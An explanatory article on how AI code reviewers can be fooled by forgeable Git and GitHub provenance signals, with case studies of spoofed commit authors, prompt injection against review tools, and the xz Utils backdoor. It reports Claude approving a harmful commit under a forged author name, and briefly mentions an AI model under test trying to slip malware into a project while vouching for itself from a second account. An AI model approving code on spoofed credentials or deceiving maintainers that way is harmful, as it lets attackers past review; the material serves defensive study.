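# AI code reviewers and their trust in unauthenticated provenance signals

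## What a code reviewer sees, and which parts can be forged

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Much of this happens on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. GitHub is built on Git, a program that keeps a project's history as a chain of saved changes called commits. A developer proposes merging one or more commits into the project by opening a pull request, which has a title, a description and a discussion. Reviewers comment on it and approve or reject it, and someone with the necessary permission merges it.

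Language models now do part of this reading. An AI code reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools, that reads a proposed change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that AI took part in reviewing one of every seven pull requests in late 2025.

Any reviewer, human or machine, works from the diff (the lines that the change adds and removes) and the metadata (everything that accompanies the diff, such as the author name, commit message, branch name and description). Much of the metadata consists of provenance signals, which are statements about where the change came from or what it has already been through. Some of these are authenticated, meaning they are tied to their source by a check that an outsider cannot pass, such as a login or a cryptographic signature. Others are plain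 text that anyone can type. The two can look much the same on the screen and in a model's prompt.

### From a laptop to a merge

Suppose a developer, Ana, notices that a library misreads dates at the end of February, and fixes it by changing two lines.

Ana edits the file on her own machine and runs Git's commit command. Git stores a snapshot of the files, a pointer to the previous commit, Ana's message, the date, and two names with email addresses. It then computes a hash of all this, a short string that serves as the commit's name. Changing even one letter in the commit changes the hash. At this point the commit exists only on Ana's laptop, and nobody has checked any of it, including the names, which are whatever her settings contain.

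Next she pushes the commit to GitHub, which requires her to log in, the first real check in the process. Like most outside contributors, she can't write to the project itself, so she pushes to her own copy and opens a pull request from there. GitHub records which account opened it. Ana can write whatever she likes in the title, the description and the name of the branch (the separate line of work that holds her fix).

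Automated tests then run, and GitHub shows the results beside the pull request. Other people leave comments and reviews. By now the reviewer has the diff, the commits with their names and messages, Ana's description, the account name, the test results and the discussion. Some facts reach the reviewer twice. For example, GitHub reports that the tests passed, and Ana may write the same in her description, but only GitHub's report comes from the system that ran the tests.

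Merging also alters the record, so someone who later reads the project's history may find different evidence from what the original reviewer had. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, the "rebase and merge" option creates modified copies of the commits and adds them without signature verification, because GitHub does not hold the contributor's signing key. A squash merge combines several commits into one and lists their authors as co-authors.

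### Author, committer and pusher

A Git commit names an author, who originally wrote the work, and a committer, who last applied it. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* gives the example of a core member applying a patch that somebody else sent in. By default, `git log` shows the author's name and email, the date and the message, but not the committer.

Both fields are free text that Git takes from settings on the user's machine. According to the manual page for Git's commit command, Git does not enforce any particular form of name, and the name "has no effect on authentication". Ana can therefore log in to her own account and make commits under anyone's name.

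*Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) adds a third role, the pusher, which is the account that sends commits to the server. GitHub authenticates only the pusher. But according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, it credits a commit by matching the email address in the commit to an address on some account, and links the commit to that account's profile. The link gives the account no access to the repository, which is the project's store of code, but it does put a familiar profile beside the change.

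Holtgrave and colleagues tested this in their own repository by pushing a commit under the email address of Dependabot, the GitHub bot that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. GitHub displayed the commit just like a real Dependabot one. GitHub also does not notify users when another account pushes commits under their email address.

One defence of GitHub's design is that people often push old commits in bulk that they did not write, and crediting all of them to the pusher would falsify the history. Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, has also argued that spoofing was never a major concern because nobody can push to a repository without access. His argument holds for direct pushes but is much weaker for pull requests, where a reviewer sees a stranger's commit before anyone has granted the stranger access.

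Rejecting every commit whose author, committer and pusher don't match would often flag legitimate work. Holtgrave and colleagues collected 437,211 commits pushed to 7,546 repositories between April and July 2024, and the same account filled all three roles in only 30.1% of them. In 85.9% of the repositories, at least one push came from an account that was not also the author or committer. Such mismatches occur when bots push on behalf of people, mirrors copy whole projects, or maintainers apply other people's patches.

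The profile behind the link is weak evidence too. When a user adds an email address to a GitHub account, GitHub credits old commits made with that address to the user before they confirm that they own it. The same researchers counted 573,043 addresses in the histories of widely used projects that an outsider could claim this way, gaining credit for the past contributions made with them.

### What a signature adds

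Commit signing is the standard remedy. The developer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and uploads the public one to GitHub. Each time the developer commits, Git gathers the snapshot, the message and the names, and a signing program on the developer's machine signs a hash of them with the private key. Git then adds the signature to the commit. When GitHub receives the commit, it checks the signature against the public key and checks that the committer's email address is associated with that key and that account. If both checks pass, GitHub labels the commit "Verified".

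GitHub's "Verified" label covers only the committer. Someone who signs with a valid key but enters another person's name as author still gets "Verified", unless the named author has turned on vigilant mode, in which case GitHub shows "Partially verified". Vigilant mode is off by default, and without it an unsigned commit gets no label, so a forged unsigned commit looks the same as a genuine one.

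GitHub also uses its own key to sign most commits that people make through its website. Such a signature shows that somebody was logged in to the account. Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* that an attacker with a stolen login can therefore produce "Verified" commits in the browser. The attacker could not do this if the signature required a key that never leaves the developer's machine. GitHub stores the result of its check when the commit arrives and does not revisit it, so the label remains even if the owner later revokes the key.

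Few developers sign their commits. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, examined 60 popular repositories from April 2020 to the end of 2024. Holtgrave and colleagues studied 50,328 projects that other software depends on. Shittu and colleagues followed 71,694 developers across all their public repositories. The raw signing totals differ considerably between studies, and they fall sharply when GitHub's own signatures are excluded.

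| Study | Commits examined | Signed, all commits | Signed, without GitHub's web signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kancherla | 869,437 | 33.27% | 9.65% (bots also left out) |
| Holtgrave and colleagues | 25.9 million | 15.7% | 5.0% |
| Shittu and colleagues | 16.1 million | 24.05% | 5.25% |

Signing is also rare when counted by person. In Holtgrave's projects, 95.4% of committers had never signed a commit. Of the developers in Shittu's sample who committed from outside the website, 5.94% had ever signed a commit made that way, and 42.33% of those signers had made unsigned commits after their last signed one. Signing rates also vary by field. Sharma and Kancherla found valid signatures on 28.35% of commits in security projects and 2.55% in machine learning projects. The largest count, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026), found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. Nearly all of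 these signatures are in PGP, the format GitHub uses for its web signatures, so commits made on the website probably account for much of this figure too.

If about 95 in 100 locally made commits are unsigned, a missing signature is very weak evidence of forgery. A failed check is also weak evidence, since roughly one in eight local signatures in Shittu's data did not verify on GitHub, mostly because no account had registered the key. If a project requires signatures, GitHub can block every commit without a valid one, so reviewers don't have to interpret missing signatures.

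### Four questions

A valid signature, a known name and passed tests bear on four different questions: whether the content is unaltered, who sent it, whether the sender was allowed to send it, and whether the code is safe. A reviewer can easily merge these signals into a general impression that the change is fine.

A commit's hash can be used to check that its content is intact. Anyone who asks Git for a commit by its hash gets exactly the files that went into it, or an error. But a correct hash doesn't show who sent the commit. The false Dependabot commit had a correct hash too, because everything in it, including the wrong name, was exactly as the researcher had made it.

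Jacob Ginesin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that a signed commit can have more than one valid hash (The Hacker News, July 2026). An outsider without the signing key can produce a re-encoded copy with the same files, author and date, a signature that still passes, and a different hash. Since the files are identical, this does not let anyone slip in different code, but a blocklist that identifies bad commits by hash can miss the copy.

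Even a valid signature from the person named doesn't establish that they may still put code into a company's product. If an engineer signs a commit and leaves the company the next month, GitHub correctly keeps the "Verified" label, because the engineer did sign it. Permission depends on the company's access list, which isn't part of the signature.

Finally, permission to commit code does not make the code safe. In 2024, a trusted maintainer with commit rights to xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, added a backdoor and presented it as routine maintenance. Honest developers with full permission also write security bugs regularly, which is why projects review the work of their own staff.

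### How an AI code reviewer is assembled

Alexopoulos and colleagues describe two common forms of AI code reviewer. Some projects run a general coding agent inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Others install a specialised product, such as CodeRabbit, whose inner workings they cannot see. The first form is easier to examine, and strapi, an open-source project with 71,100 stars on GitHub, has a public example built on Anthropic's Claude Code.

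The review starts when an author opens a pull request or marks it ready for review. A temporary machine fetches a copy of the repository and launches Claude Code with instructions from strapi's developers to review code quality and security, particularly input checks and login logic. Another setting lists the tools the model may use, including one for commenting on single lines. Such agents can also search the project's files and history and consult the web. The model posts its verdict as comments on the pull request, and the project's rules determine whether that verdict counts towards a merge.

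freeCodeCamp's *How to Build a Secure AI PR Reviewer with Claude* sets out a more cautious pipeline. Its program takes the diff, removes passwords and similar secrets, shortens what is left and sends that to the model. It demands an answer in a fixed format and treats a malformed answer as a failed review.

Most tools give the model more than the diff. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai et al., 2026) reports that the review tool PR-Agent puts the title, branch name and description into its prompt, and that CodeRabbit uses the title, description and commit messages. In a repository of Flutter, Google's toolkit for building apps, the instructions for a Gemini-based reviewer tell the model to fetch the pull request's title, body and metadata. In *review-pr* (2026), an audit of a ready-made review skill for AI agents, the security company Snyk found that the skill gives the model the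 description, author and comments. Snyk rated this a medium risk because outsiders write that text.

*Agent Prompt*, a published copy of the instructions for Claude Code's security review command, shows that the command gives the model the list of changed files, the diff and the output of Git's history command. By default, that output includes the free-text field containing the author's name and email. The model does not receive the account that pushed the commit or the result of any signature check. It may run further history commands, and one option displays signatures. But Git can verify a signature only if the signer's public key is already on the machine, as Sharma and Kancherla note, and collecting those keys for every contributor is tedious.

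Passing metadata to the reviewer is useful because a diff that deletes a check looks the same whether the check was redundant or essential, and the description may be the only place where the developer explains which. Shahriar and colleagues point out that researchers usually test a vulnerability detector as though its verdict depended on the code alone, but in use the verdict is a function *f*(*C*, *S*) of the context *C* and the code *S*. The answer to "does this change do what its author intended?" has to depend on *C*, but the answer to "does this code contain a vulnerability?" should depend only on *S*, regardless of who signed the change or how strongly the description recommends it. An AI reviewer usually answers both questions in one pass, from the same prompt.

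### Misleading claims and prompt injection

Text from outsiders can distort a model's review in two ways, which need different defences. Prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads, such as a line in the description telling the reviewer to report no problems. A misleading claim is a false statement about the change that the model treats as evidence, such as a line crediting an outsider's change to the head of security. Either can appear in the metadata or in the diff itself, for instance in a code comment.

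Developers of review tools mostly warn about prompt injection. freeCodeCamp tells readers to treat every diff as untrusted input because of it. Anthropic's help pages describe a security review action that starts automatically on each new pull request, but the notes to Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review* warn that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is only for trusted pull requests. The notes recommend a setting that requires a maintainer to approve each outside contributor's run, so that a person decides whether to trust the contributor before the tool reviews the code.

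A filter can look for orders to the reviewer, because an honest pull request has little reason to contain any. Shahriar and colleagues cite several studies in which input cleaning and protective instructions caught such explicit attacks. A filter can't identify a false claim the same way, because the wording may be exactly what an honest contributor would write, and only a fact outside the text makes it false. A defense therefore has to check the claim against a record that the contributor could not write, or keep the claim from the model.

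### Who can write each signal

GitHub could make some of this easier. In a 2025 conference talk on the attribution study, Holtgrave asked it to stop crediting commits through unconfirmed email addresses, to display the pusher, and to distinguish its own signatures from those of developers. Holtgrave also proposed adding author signatures to Git commits, which can currently hold only the committer's signature. The table describes the signals as they work now. In several rows, a login or signature establishes who made a statement, but whether the statement is true has to be checked separately.

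| Signal | Who can write it | What would authenticate it |
|---|---|---|
| Author name and email | Anyone who makes a commit | A signature from the author's own key, where author and committer are the same person |
| Committer name and email | Anyone who makes a commit | A valid signature from a key on the committer's account |
| Commit date | Anyone who makes a commit | GitHub's own record of when the commit arrived |
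| Commit message and co-author lines | Anyone who makes a commit | A signature ties the text to the committer; each co-author would have to confirm separately |
| Profile link beside a commit | GitHub, from the email address in the commit | A confirmed address together with a valid signature |
| Account that pushed or opened the pull request | GitHub, from the login | The login itself, unless someone has stolen it |
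| Title, description and branch name | The contributor | The login shows who wrote them; claims inside them need separate checks |
| Comments | Any account that may comment | The login shows who wrote them |
| "Verified" label | GitHub | The signature check behind it; the key shows whether the developer or GitHub signed |
| Statement that someone approved the change | Anyone who can write in the pull request | A review that GitHub recorded from that person's account, for this version of the code |
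| Statement that tests passed | Anyone who can write in the pull request | The result from the test system itself, for this exact commit |
| Stated origin of a built package | Whoever publishes the package | An attestation, which is a signed, machine-readable statement, from the system that built it |

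## Forged commit authors, from PHP in 2021 to a Claude-based reviewer in 2026

Git stores whatever author name a developer enters, so forging one takes seconds. Attackers did this in three well-documented break-ins between 2021 and 2025, all at projects with human maintainers. Each time, they also had a working password or access token that let them change the code, and the false name helped the change pass for routine work. In April 2026, the security company Manifold Security gave an AI reviewer a harmful change under a false author name, and the reviewer approved it.

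### Two false commits at PHP

PHP is a programming language common on websites. In early 2021 its developers kept the official source code on their own server, where anyone could read it and approved developers could push commits. On Sunday 28 March someone pushed a commit in the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, the project's founder. Later that day another followed in the name of Nikita Popov, one of the most prominent maintainers. PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021) gives the commit messages as "typo fix", but the commits added a backdoor that would have let a visitor to a website run code on its server.

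Popov later explained that contributors noticed the change during a routine review of code that had already been committed. According to WeLiveSecurity (2021), Markus Staab, Michael Voříšek and Jake Birchall saw it first. Voříšek asked what the new line was for, and Birchall answered that it ran code taken from the visitor's request. They had read the change closely even though the commit carried the founder's name. PHP.Watch remarks that the attacker had barely tried to disguise what the code did.

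Popov removed the backdoor a little over five hours after it was added, judging by the server's log and the time recorded on the removal commit. The attacker then restored it with the commit in Popov's name. The name was a clever choice because Popov had just been working on those lines. Levi Morrison, another PHP developer, removed the backdoor again. Both false commits had gone to a branch due for release at the end of the year, so no published version of PHP contained them.

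Working out what access the attacker had took longer. Popov at first cut off Lerdorf's account, then realised that anyone with permission to push could have used Lerdorf's name. Neither push appeared in the server's usual records. In the announcement the next day, Nikita Popov (2021) therefore wrote that everything pointed to a break-in at the server rather than at one person's account. But the web server's log, which Popov shared on 6 April, showed that someone had logged in with passwords for Lerdorf's and Popov's accounts after ten rejected requests. PHP.Watch reports that the attacker may have obtained the user database from a separate server, which stored passwords in an outdated format that modern hardware can often reverse.

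The name on each forged PHP commit matched the account that pushed it, so a reviewer who compared the two would have found nothing wrong. A required signature would have been harder to get past, because the attacker would have needed a key from Lerdorf's or Popov's own machine as well as a password.

PHP's developers saw this at once. They moved the official code to GitHub, made two-factor login compulsory, and discussed requiring signed commits in the replies to Popov's announcement, where Lerdorf thought they could require them for the main source code. But in April 2024, Rethans (2024) was still asking the other developers, in *Requiring GPG Commit Signing*, what they thought of requiring signed commits. One replied that they had thought signing had been compulsory since the move three years earlier.

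### Commits posing as Dependabot

Between 8 and 11 July 2023, attackers began adding malicious commits to hundreds of public and private GitHub repositories. Most victims were Indonesian users. The commits had the message "fix" and named dependabot[bot], GitHub's dependency-update bot, as their author. *Surprise*, an investigation by Checkmarx, the security company that found the attack, describes two kinds of change. One added an automated job that sent the project's stored secrets to the attackers. The other added a line to every existing JavaScript file, which led to the theft of passwords typed into the finished website.

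The attackers used stolen personal access tokens, which are strings that let a program act as a particular GitHub user. Developers usually keep such a token on their own machine, and it works without a second login step. Checkmarx confirmed the theft by inspecting the account activity of some victims, with their permission. It couldn't establish how the attackers had collected the tokens, but suspected malicious software packages on the victims' computers. Most victims couldn't see that someone else was using their token, because GitHub showed that activity only to enterprise customers.

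Checkmarx's scanners flagged the commits as unusual. The company first noticed them on 24 July, 16 days after the attack began, and wrote to the owners of the affected repositories.

Checkmarx believed the attackers posed as Dependabot because they knew that "many developers do not check the actual changes of dependabot". In a blog post that August, GitHub likewise described attackers who set the name to dependabot[bot] to make users trust a commit. A bot is also good cover because few people would think of questioning it about an odd commit, whereas a colleague might ask Lerdorf about one, as Voříšek in effect did.

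Yet Dependabot's name should have made these commits look stranger. The bot uses pull requests to raise the version numbers of dependencies, and it has no reason to add a job that handles secrets or edit every JavaScript file in a project. A reader could have caught the mismatch by comparing the change with the bot's normal work, without knowing anything about signatures or tokens. GitHub also advised repository owners to check content, specifically to watch for new workflow files (which define automated jobs) and unexpected changes to JavaScript.

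### The tj-actions compromise

The component tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a change touches. Projects run it in their automated jobs on GitHub, and by March 2025 more than 23,000 repositories used it. Many of them referenced it by a version tag, such as v35. A tag is a label attached to a commit, and although it looks permanent, anyone with write access can usually move it to another commit.

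Esler (2025) reports in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* that on 14 March 2025, at 16:57 UTC, an attacker pointed all 361 of the action's tags to a malicious commit. Jobs that fetched the action by its tag then printed their own passwords and keys into their logs, which anyone can read in public projects.

The malicious commit listed renovate[bot], a dependency bot much like Dependabot, as its author. The attacker had copied the details of a genuine Renovate commit in the same repository, including its routine message about lock file maintenance.

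Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the real access back through three other projects' repositories:

- In November 2024 a maintainer of SpotBugs, a tool that finds errors in Java programs, put a personal access token into an automated job. A malicious pull request exposed the token on 6 December.
- On 11 March 2025 the attacker used that token to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. From there the attacker stole the token of someone who also maintained reviewdog, a group of code-checking components.
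- With the reviewdog token, the attacker altered a component that tj-actions ran in its own jobs. This yielded a token with permission to write to tj-actions.

GitHub checked these tokens and they were valid. Before the wider attack, the attacker targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase with a commit that bore the name of GitHub's automation bot. A Coinbase project ran the malicious version at 15:10 on 14 March and leaked a token. A maintainer removed the job at 16:37 after a security report, and Coinbase told Unit 42 that the attack had done no damage. Twenty minutes after the removal, the attacker moved all the tags.

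Accounts differ on whether the false Renovate commit went through a pull request. Unit 42 writes that the attacker slipped it into a genuine Renovate pull request, which the project then merged automatically. Snyk's *Reconstructing the TJ Actions Changed Files GitHub Actions Compromise* (2025) describes it instead as an orphan commit, one that belonged to no branch of the project. Renovate's creator described it the same way, partly from memory, in a comment on *Tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action Compromised*, and added that the attacker used the false name for camouflage, not to persuade a maintainer to accept anything. The orphan account seems likelier, because Snyk rebuilt the attack with harmless code and showed that it works without a merge, as long as the attacker can move the tags. If that account is right, no reviewer, human or machine, had a chance to reject the commit.

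The security company StepSecurity made the discovery with a tool that monitors the network connections of automated jobs. The tool raised an alert because the component contacted an unexpected address, not because of anything to do with authorship. Sharma (2025) published the warning the same day in *Harden-Runner detection*.

### What the pushing account and the signature would have shown

GitHub authenticates the account that pushes a commit. Comparing that account with the author's name can reveal a forgery, but honest commits often mismatch too, as Holtgrave and colleagues found. The same comparison would have failed at PHP, which ran its own server, because the intruder had logged in as the people named. It would have shown a mismatch in the other two attacks, since the false Dependabot commits came through the victims' own accounts and the tj-actions token belonged to the project's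 bot account, not to Renovate.

Signatures are more useful for checking a bot than for checking people, most of whom never sign. When a contributor always signs, a missing signature is strong evidence of forgery. According to Renovate's author, the real Renovate bot signs its commits, and the forged commit had no valid signature. Renovate's author also concedes that most people neither look at the signature label nor enforce signing.

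A language model can detect this clue. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes a reviewer that the software company Datadog runs on its own code. It gives a language model the diff and metadata such as the author, and asks whether the change is malicious. The engineers showed it a commit they present as the one from tj-actions, though Unit 42 places that commit in the reviewdog stage of the same campaign. The model called the commit malicious, citing mainly the hidden code that stole secrets. It also listed a misleading commit message and the missing signature as warning signs.

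The test used a known attack, which the model may have seen described in training. Datadog's wider figures are good, but the reviewer could still be missing attacks. The false positive rate is 0.03%, or about three false alarms a week at nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. The reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless changes correctly cleared, is above 93.5%. If the reviewer clears nearly all harmless changes, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% means it detects about 87% of malicious ones, so it could be missing as many as one in eight. Still, the tj-actions example shows that giving a model metadata doesn't necessarily make it more lenient.

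An attacker doesn't need a stolen token to show readers a famous name on a commit. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* examines a commit that appears to belong to actions/checkout, a standard component for fetching a project's code, although nobody ever merged it. The commit carries the name and picture of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel. GitHub displays commits from anyone's copy of a project at a web address that looks like the original project's, and it chooses the picture based on the email address in the commit.

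### Manifold Security's demonstration

A forged author name alone is little use to an outsider if someone with permission must still read and merge the change. It is more useful if an automated reviewer can approve the change and relies on the name when doing so.

Manifold Security used two Git commands to make a harmful commit appear to come from a trusted developer. Anthropic's Claude approved the commit in an automated review. The Register covered the case on 16 April 2026 in *Git identity spoof fools Claude into giving bad code the nod*.

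SC Media's *AI code reviewer fooled by spoofed developer identity* adds that Manifold had configured the workflow to automatically approve requests from "recognized industry legends". The interpretation depends on this detail. SC Media also stresses that the weakness is in trusting the author field, not in Git itself.

Manifold argues that human reviewers might question an unusual change, while false credentials can fool an AI model consistently. The PHP case supports the point about people, since Voříšek questioned a line that seemed to come from the founder. In the Dependabot case, though, Checkmarx had to tell owners about commits that had been in their repositories for weeks. The claim that a model can be fooled consistently would need repeated trials to support it, and SC Media describes one approval.

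### Whether the rule or the model was at fault

One objection is that Claude followed the workflow's instructions to approve requests from famous developers. The request had a famous developer's name on it, and Claude approved it. A ten-line script with a list of names would have done the same, so on this view Manifold tested a bad rule and the model was incidental.

The objection is right that the demonstration can't show whether the name itself swayed Claude. Testing that would require submitting the same harmful change many times under four conditions: with a famous or an unknown author, each with and without the rule. If Claude approved the change only when the rule and the famous name came together, the rule would be to blame. If it also approved the famous author's version more often than the unknown author's when there was no rule, the name would be affecting its judgement of the code.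 Manifold's published result covers one of the four conditions. Other researchers' controlled comparisons of author names are better evidence on the model's own bias.

But Claude is still partly responsible. The rule covered requests from recognised figures, and the workflow left Claude to decide whether this request came from one. Claude accepted a line of free text as proof. A careful human assistant with the same instruction might have checked which account had opened the pull request. An assistant who couldn't check could have declined to apply the exception and said why. People who write a rule like this presumably assume that a famous developer would never send malicious code, so the malicious code Claude was reviewing was itself a reason to doubt that the famous developer had sent it.

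How much weight this deserves depends on what one wants from a model in an automated process. A model that overrides explicit instructions whenever it has doubts would be hard to build on. But reporting a doubt is a smaller step, and withholding an approval usually causes only a delay while a person takes a look.

The rule is still mostly to blame for this approval, and changing it would be a better repair than using a better model. The project could list the accounts it trusts, and ordinary code could check the account GitHub authenticated against that list before the model sees anything, so the model wouldn't have to judge identity. The word "recognized" instead encourages the model to decide from memory who is famous. Even with a proper list, approval would still depend on who sent the code rather than on what the code does.

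### When the surrounding software trusts a label

Ordinary code can also get identity wrong. Anthropic offers Claude Code as a ready-made component for GitHub's automated jobs. By default, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, it can read and change a repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files, so it first checks whether the triggering account has write access. That check exempted every account whose name ended in "[bot]", because its developers assumed that an administrator had installed the tools behind those accounts. But anyone can register a GitHub app and use it to open an issue on someone else's public project.

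RyotaK, a security researcher at GMO Flatt Security, published the flaw on 1 June 2026. According to *Claude Code Action Hijack* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026), a single malicious issue could have compromised any public repository that used the component, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic rated the problems 7.8 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, paid a $4,800 bounty and fixed them in version 1.0.94.

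This case differs from Manifold's in two ways. First, the model had no part in the decision, because ordinary code let the outside account through before Claude read anything. Second, the account name was genuine. GitHub had authenticated the account, and the "[bot]" ending correctly marked it as an app. The mistake was to infer from that ending that an administrator of this project had chosen to trust the app.

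The reviewdog project had a rule with a similar weakness. It automatically invited past contributors to join the organisation with write access to its repositories, without anyone deciding whether each person should have it. When Unit 42 first investigated the tj-actions attack, this rule was a leading explanation for how the attacker got in, and reviewdog's maintainer agreed that this was possible. Later evidence pointed to the stolen token instead.

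After the tj-actions attack, even the real Renovate bot spread the malicious code. According to Renovate's author, the bot began proposing updates to the compromised component in projects that used it, as it would for any new version. Some projects had chosen to merge such updates automatically, which is not Renovate's default setting. Renovate could not detect that the tags now pointed to malicious code, and because the pull requests really came from Renovate, even a perfect identity check would not have stopped them.

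### When a name is evidence

A name can still be useful evidence under certain conditions, which this example illustrates with invented numbers. Suppose projects receive 1,000,000 pull requests, of which 1,000 are malicious and 999,000 are honest, and that 40% of the honest requests, or 399,600, carry a maintainer's name.

Suppose a system authenticates names, so that only 1% of malicious requests can carry a maintainer's name, perhaps because the attacker has stolen a login, as at PHP. That makes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 malicious requests out of the 399,600 + 10 = 399,610 that carry the name. The chance that one of these requests is malicious is about 1 in 40,000. Before looking at the name, the chance was 1 in 1,000, so a request with the name is about forty times less likely to be malicious.

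If anyone can write the name and 90% of attackers do, then 0.90 × 1,000 = 900 malicious requests have it. The total with the name is 399,600 + 900 = 400,500, so 1 in 445 of these requests is malicious. A request with a maintainer's name is now more than twice as likely to be malicious as a request picked at random, and requests without the name are safer than those with it.

| | Only 1% of attackers can use the name | Anyone can, and 90% of attackers do |
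|---|---|---|
| Honest requests with the name | 399,600 | 399,600 |
| Malicious requests with the name | 10 | 900 |
| Chance that a request with the name is malicious | 1 in 39,961 | 1 in 445 |
| Honest requests without the name | 599,400 | 599,400 |
| Malicious requests without the name | 990 | 100 |
| Chance that a request without the name is malicious | about 1 in 606 | 1 in 5,995 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

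odds after seeing the name = odds before × (share of malicious requests with the name ÷ share of honest requests with the name)

The odds start at 1 to 999. With authentication, the fraction is 0.01 ÷ 0.40 = 1/40, which lowers the odds to 1 to 39,960. Without it, the fraction is 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25, which raises them to 1 to 444, or a chance of 1 in 445.

The name is reassuring only if attackers use it less often than honest contributors do, which here means in less than 40% of their requests. At 40%, it carries no information. Authentication doesn't have to be perfect to help. Even if attackers stole access to the name in 10% of cases instead of 1%, only about one in 4,000 requests with the name would be malicious.

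The name is still no reason to reject a request, because even when anyone can write it, 444 of every 445 requests that carry it are honest. The harm comes when a reviewer reads less carefully because of the name. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of malicious changes when it reads carefully, but only 50% when it sees a maintainer's name. If it read every request carefully, it would miss 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 malicious changes. If it relaxes for maintainers' names and those names are authenticated, it misses 0.20 × 990 + 0.50 × 10 = 203. That is three more in a million requests, which a project might well accept in return for quicker reviews of 40% of its work. If anyone can write the names, the relaxed reviewer misses 0.20 × 100 + 0.50 × 900 = 470.

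Attackers also adapt to reviewers. If reviewers ignored names, attackers would gain nothing from forging them, and the share of malicious pull requests with a maintainer's name might stay low. That share rises once reviewers check requests under a maintainer's name less strictly, because attackers then have a reason to forge it. A project whose past pull requests showed that maintainers' names were a good sign could therefore make them less reliable by trusting them without authentication.

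A famous name is an even worse reason to trust a request than a maintainer's name, because maintainers send a large part of a project's honest requests, while industry legends send hardly any to a typical project. Suppose that 0.1% of honest requests carry a legend's name, which is 999 of the 999,000, and that 10% of attackers forge one, which is 100 of the 1,000. Then 100 of these 1,099 requests are malicious, or about 1 in 11. Under those assumptions, a rule like the one in Manifold's workflow would automatically approve the group of requests that most needed a careful reading.

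## Reputation built to deceive in xz Utils and the Mythos 5 incident

Attackers have posed as Rasmus Lerdorf, Dependabot and Renovate, but an attacker can also open an account under a new name, do useful work from it until people trust it, and then abuse that trust. Checks for impersonation don't catch this because nothing about the account is forged. The best-documented example is the backdoor in xz Utils, which a programmer found by chance in March 2024. In July 2026 an AI model being tested tried to get malware into another project within a day and a half, and vouched for its own code from a second account.

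### How Jia Tan came to run xz Utils

Almost every Linux machine has liblzma, the compression library that comes with xz Utils. Lasse Collin maintained xz Utils alone and unpaid for most of its history. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Russ Cox, who led development of the Go programming language at the time, used public emails and commits to reconstruct the attack that followed.

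On 29 October 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent its first patch, a small settings file for text editors. More harmless patches followed, and Collin accepted several. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's latest patch was taking too long. In May a Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the library. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered the next day that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby. Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand the project on. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

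Cox thinks the attackers probably invented Kumar and Ens to push Collin into sharing control. The pair's email addresses appeared nowhere else online, but nobody has proved that the two were connected to the attack or established who Jia Tan was. Their complaints were partly fair, because patches did wait a long time, as Collin himself had said. That must have made the complaints harder to dismiss.

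By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could push commits directly. In March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time and became the contact for xz bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds malformed input to open-source programs. That June another newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed code that the backdoor later relied on. Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, the first with the backdoor, on 24 February 2024, and 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jansen then reappeared to ask Debian, a major Linux distribution, to adopt 5.6.1.

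### The repository and the release archive

Linux distributions often build a program from its release archive instead of its repository. The archive is a compressed bundle that the maintainer prepares and uploads. For C projects like xz, it normally contains extra build files that the maintainer's tools generate, so users don't have to install those tools. People therefore expect the archive to differ from the repository, and hardly anyone compared the two.

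Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. The repository held the disguised harmful code in binary files that looked like samples for testing the decompressor. A compression project needs such samples, including deliberately damaged ones. The build file that activated the code was only in the archive, so anyone who built xz from the repository got a working program without the backdoor. GitHub's diff of a binary file shows little more than that the file changed, so a reviewer of the commit had almost nothing to read.

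Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, was measuring the database's performance on a test version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. A login took 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He also remembered that Valgrind, a tool that checks for memory errors, had reported odd errors after recent updates. Freund traced both problems to a backdoor in liblzma, warned Debian and a private security list, and published his findings on 29 March 2024. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on other people's machines through the login service. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable ones.

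### Which checks would have caught it

Jia Tan would have passed every identity check in common use. The commits came from Jia Tan's own account, and the release archives had valid signatures from Jia Tan's key. Collin had granted Jia Tan permission, and Jia Tan had already made hundreds of ordinary commits. Requiring a passport might have deterred a lone fraudster, but many honest contributors use pseudonyms, and a well-funded group could find someone with a real passport.

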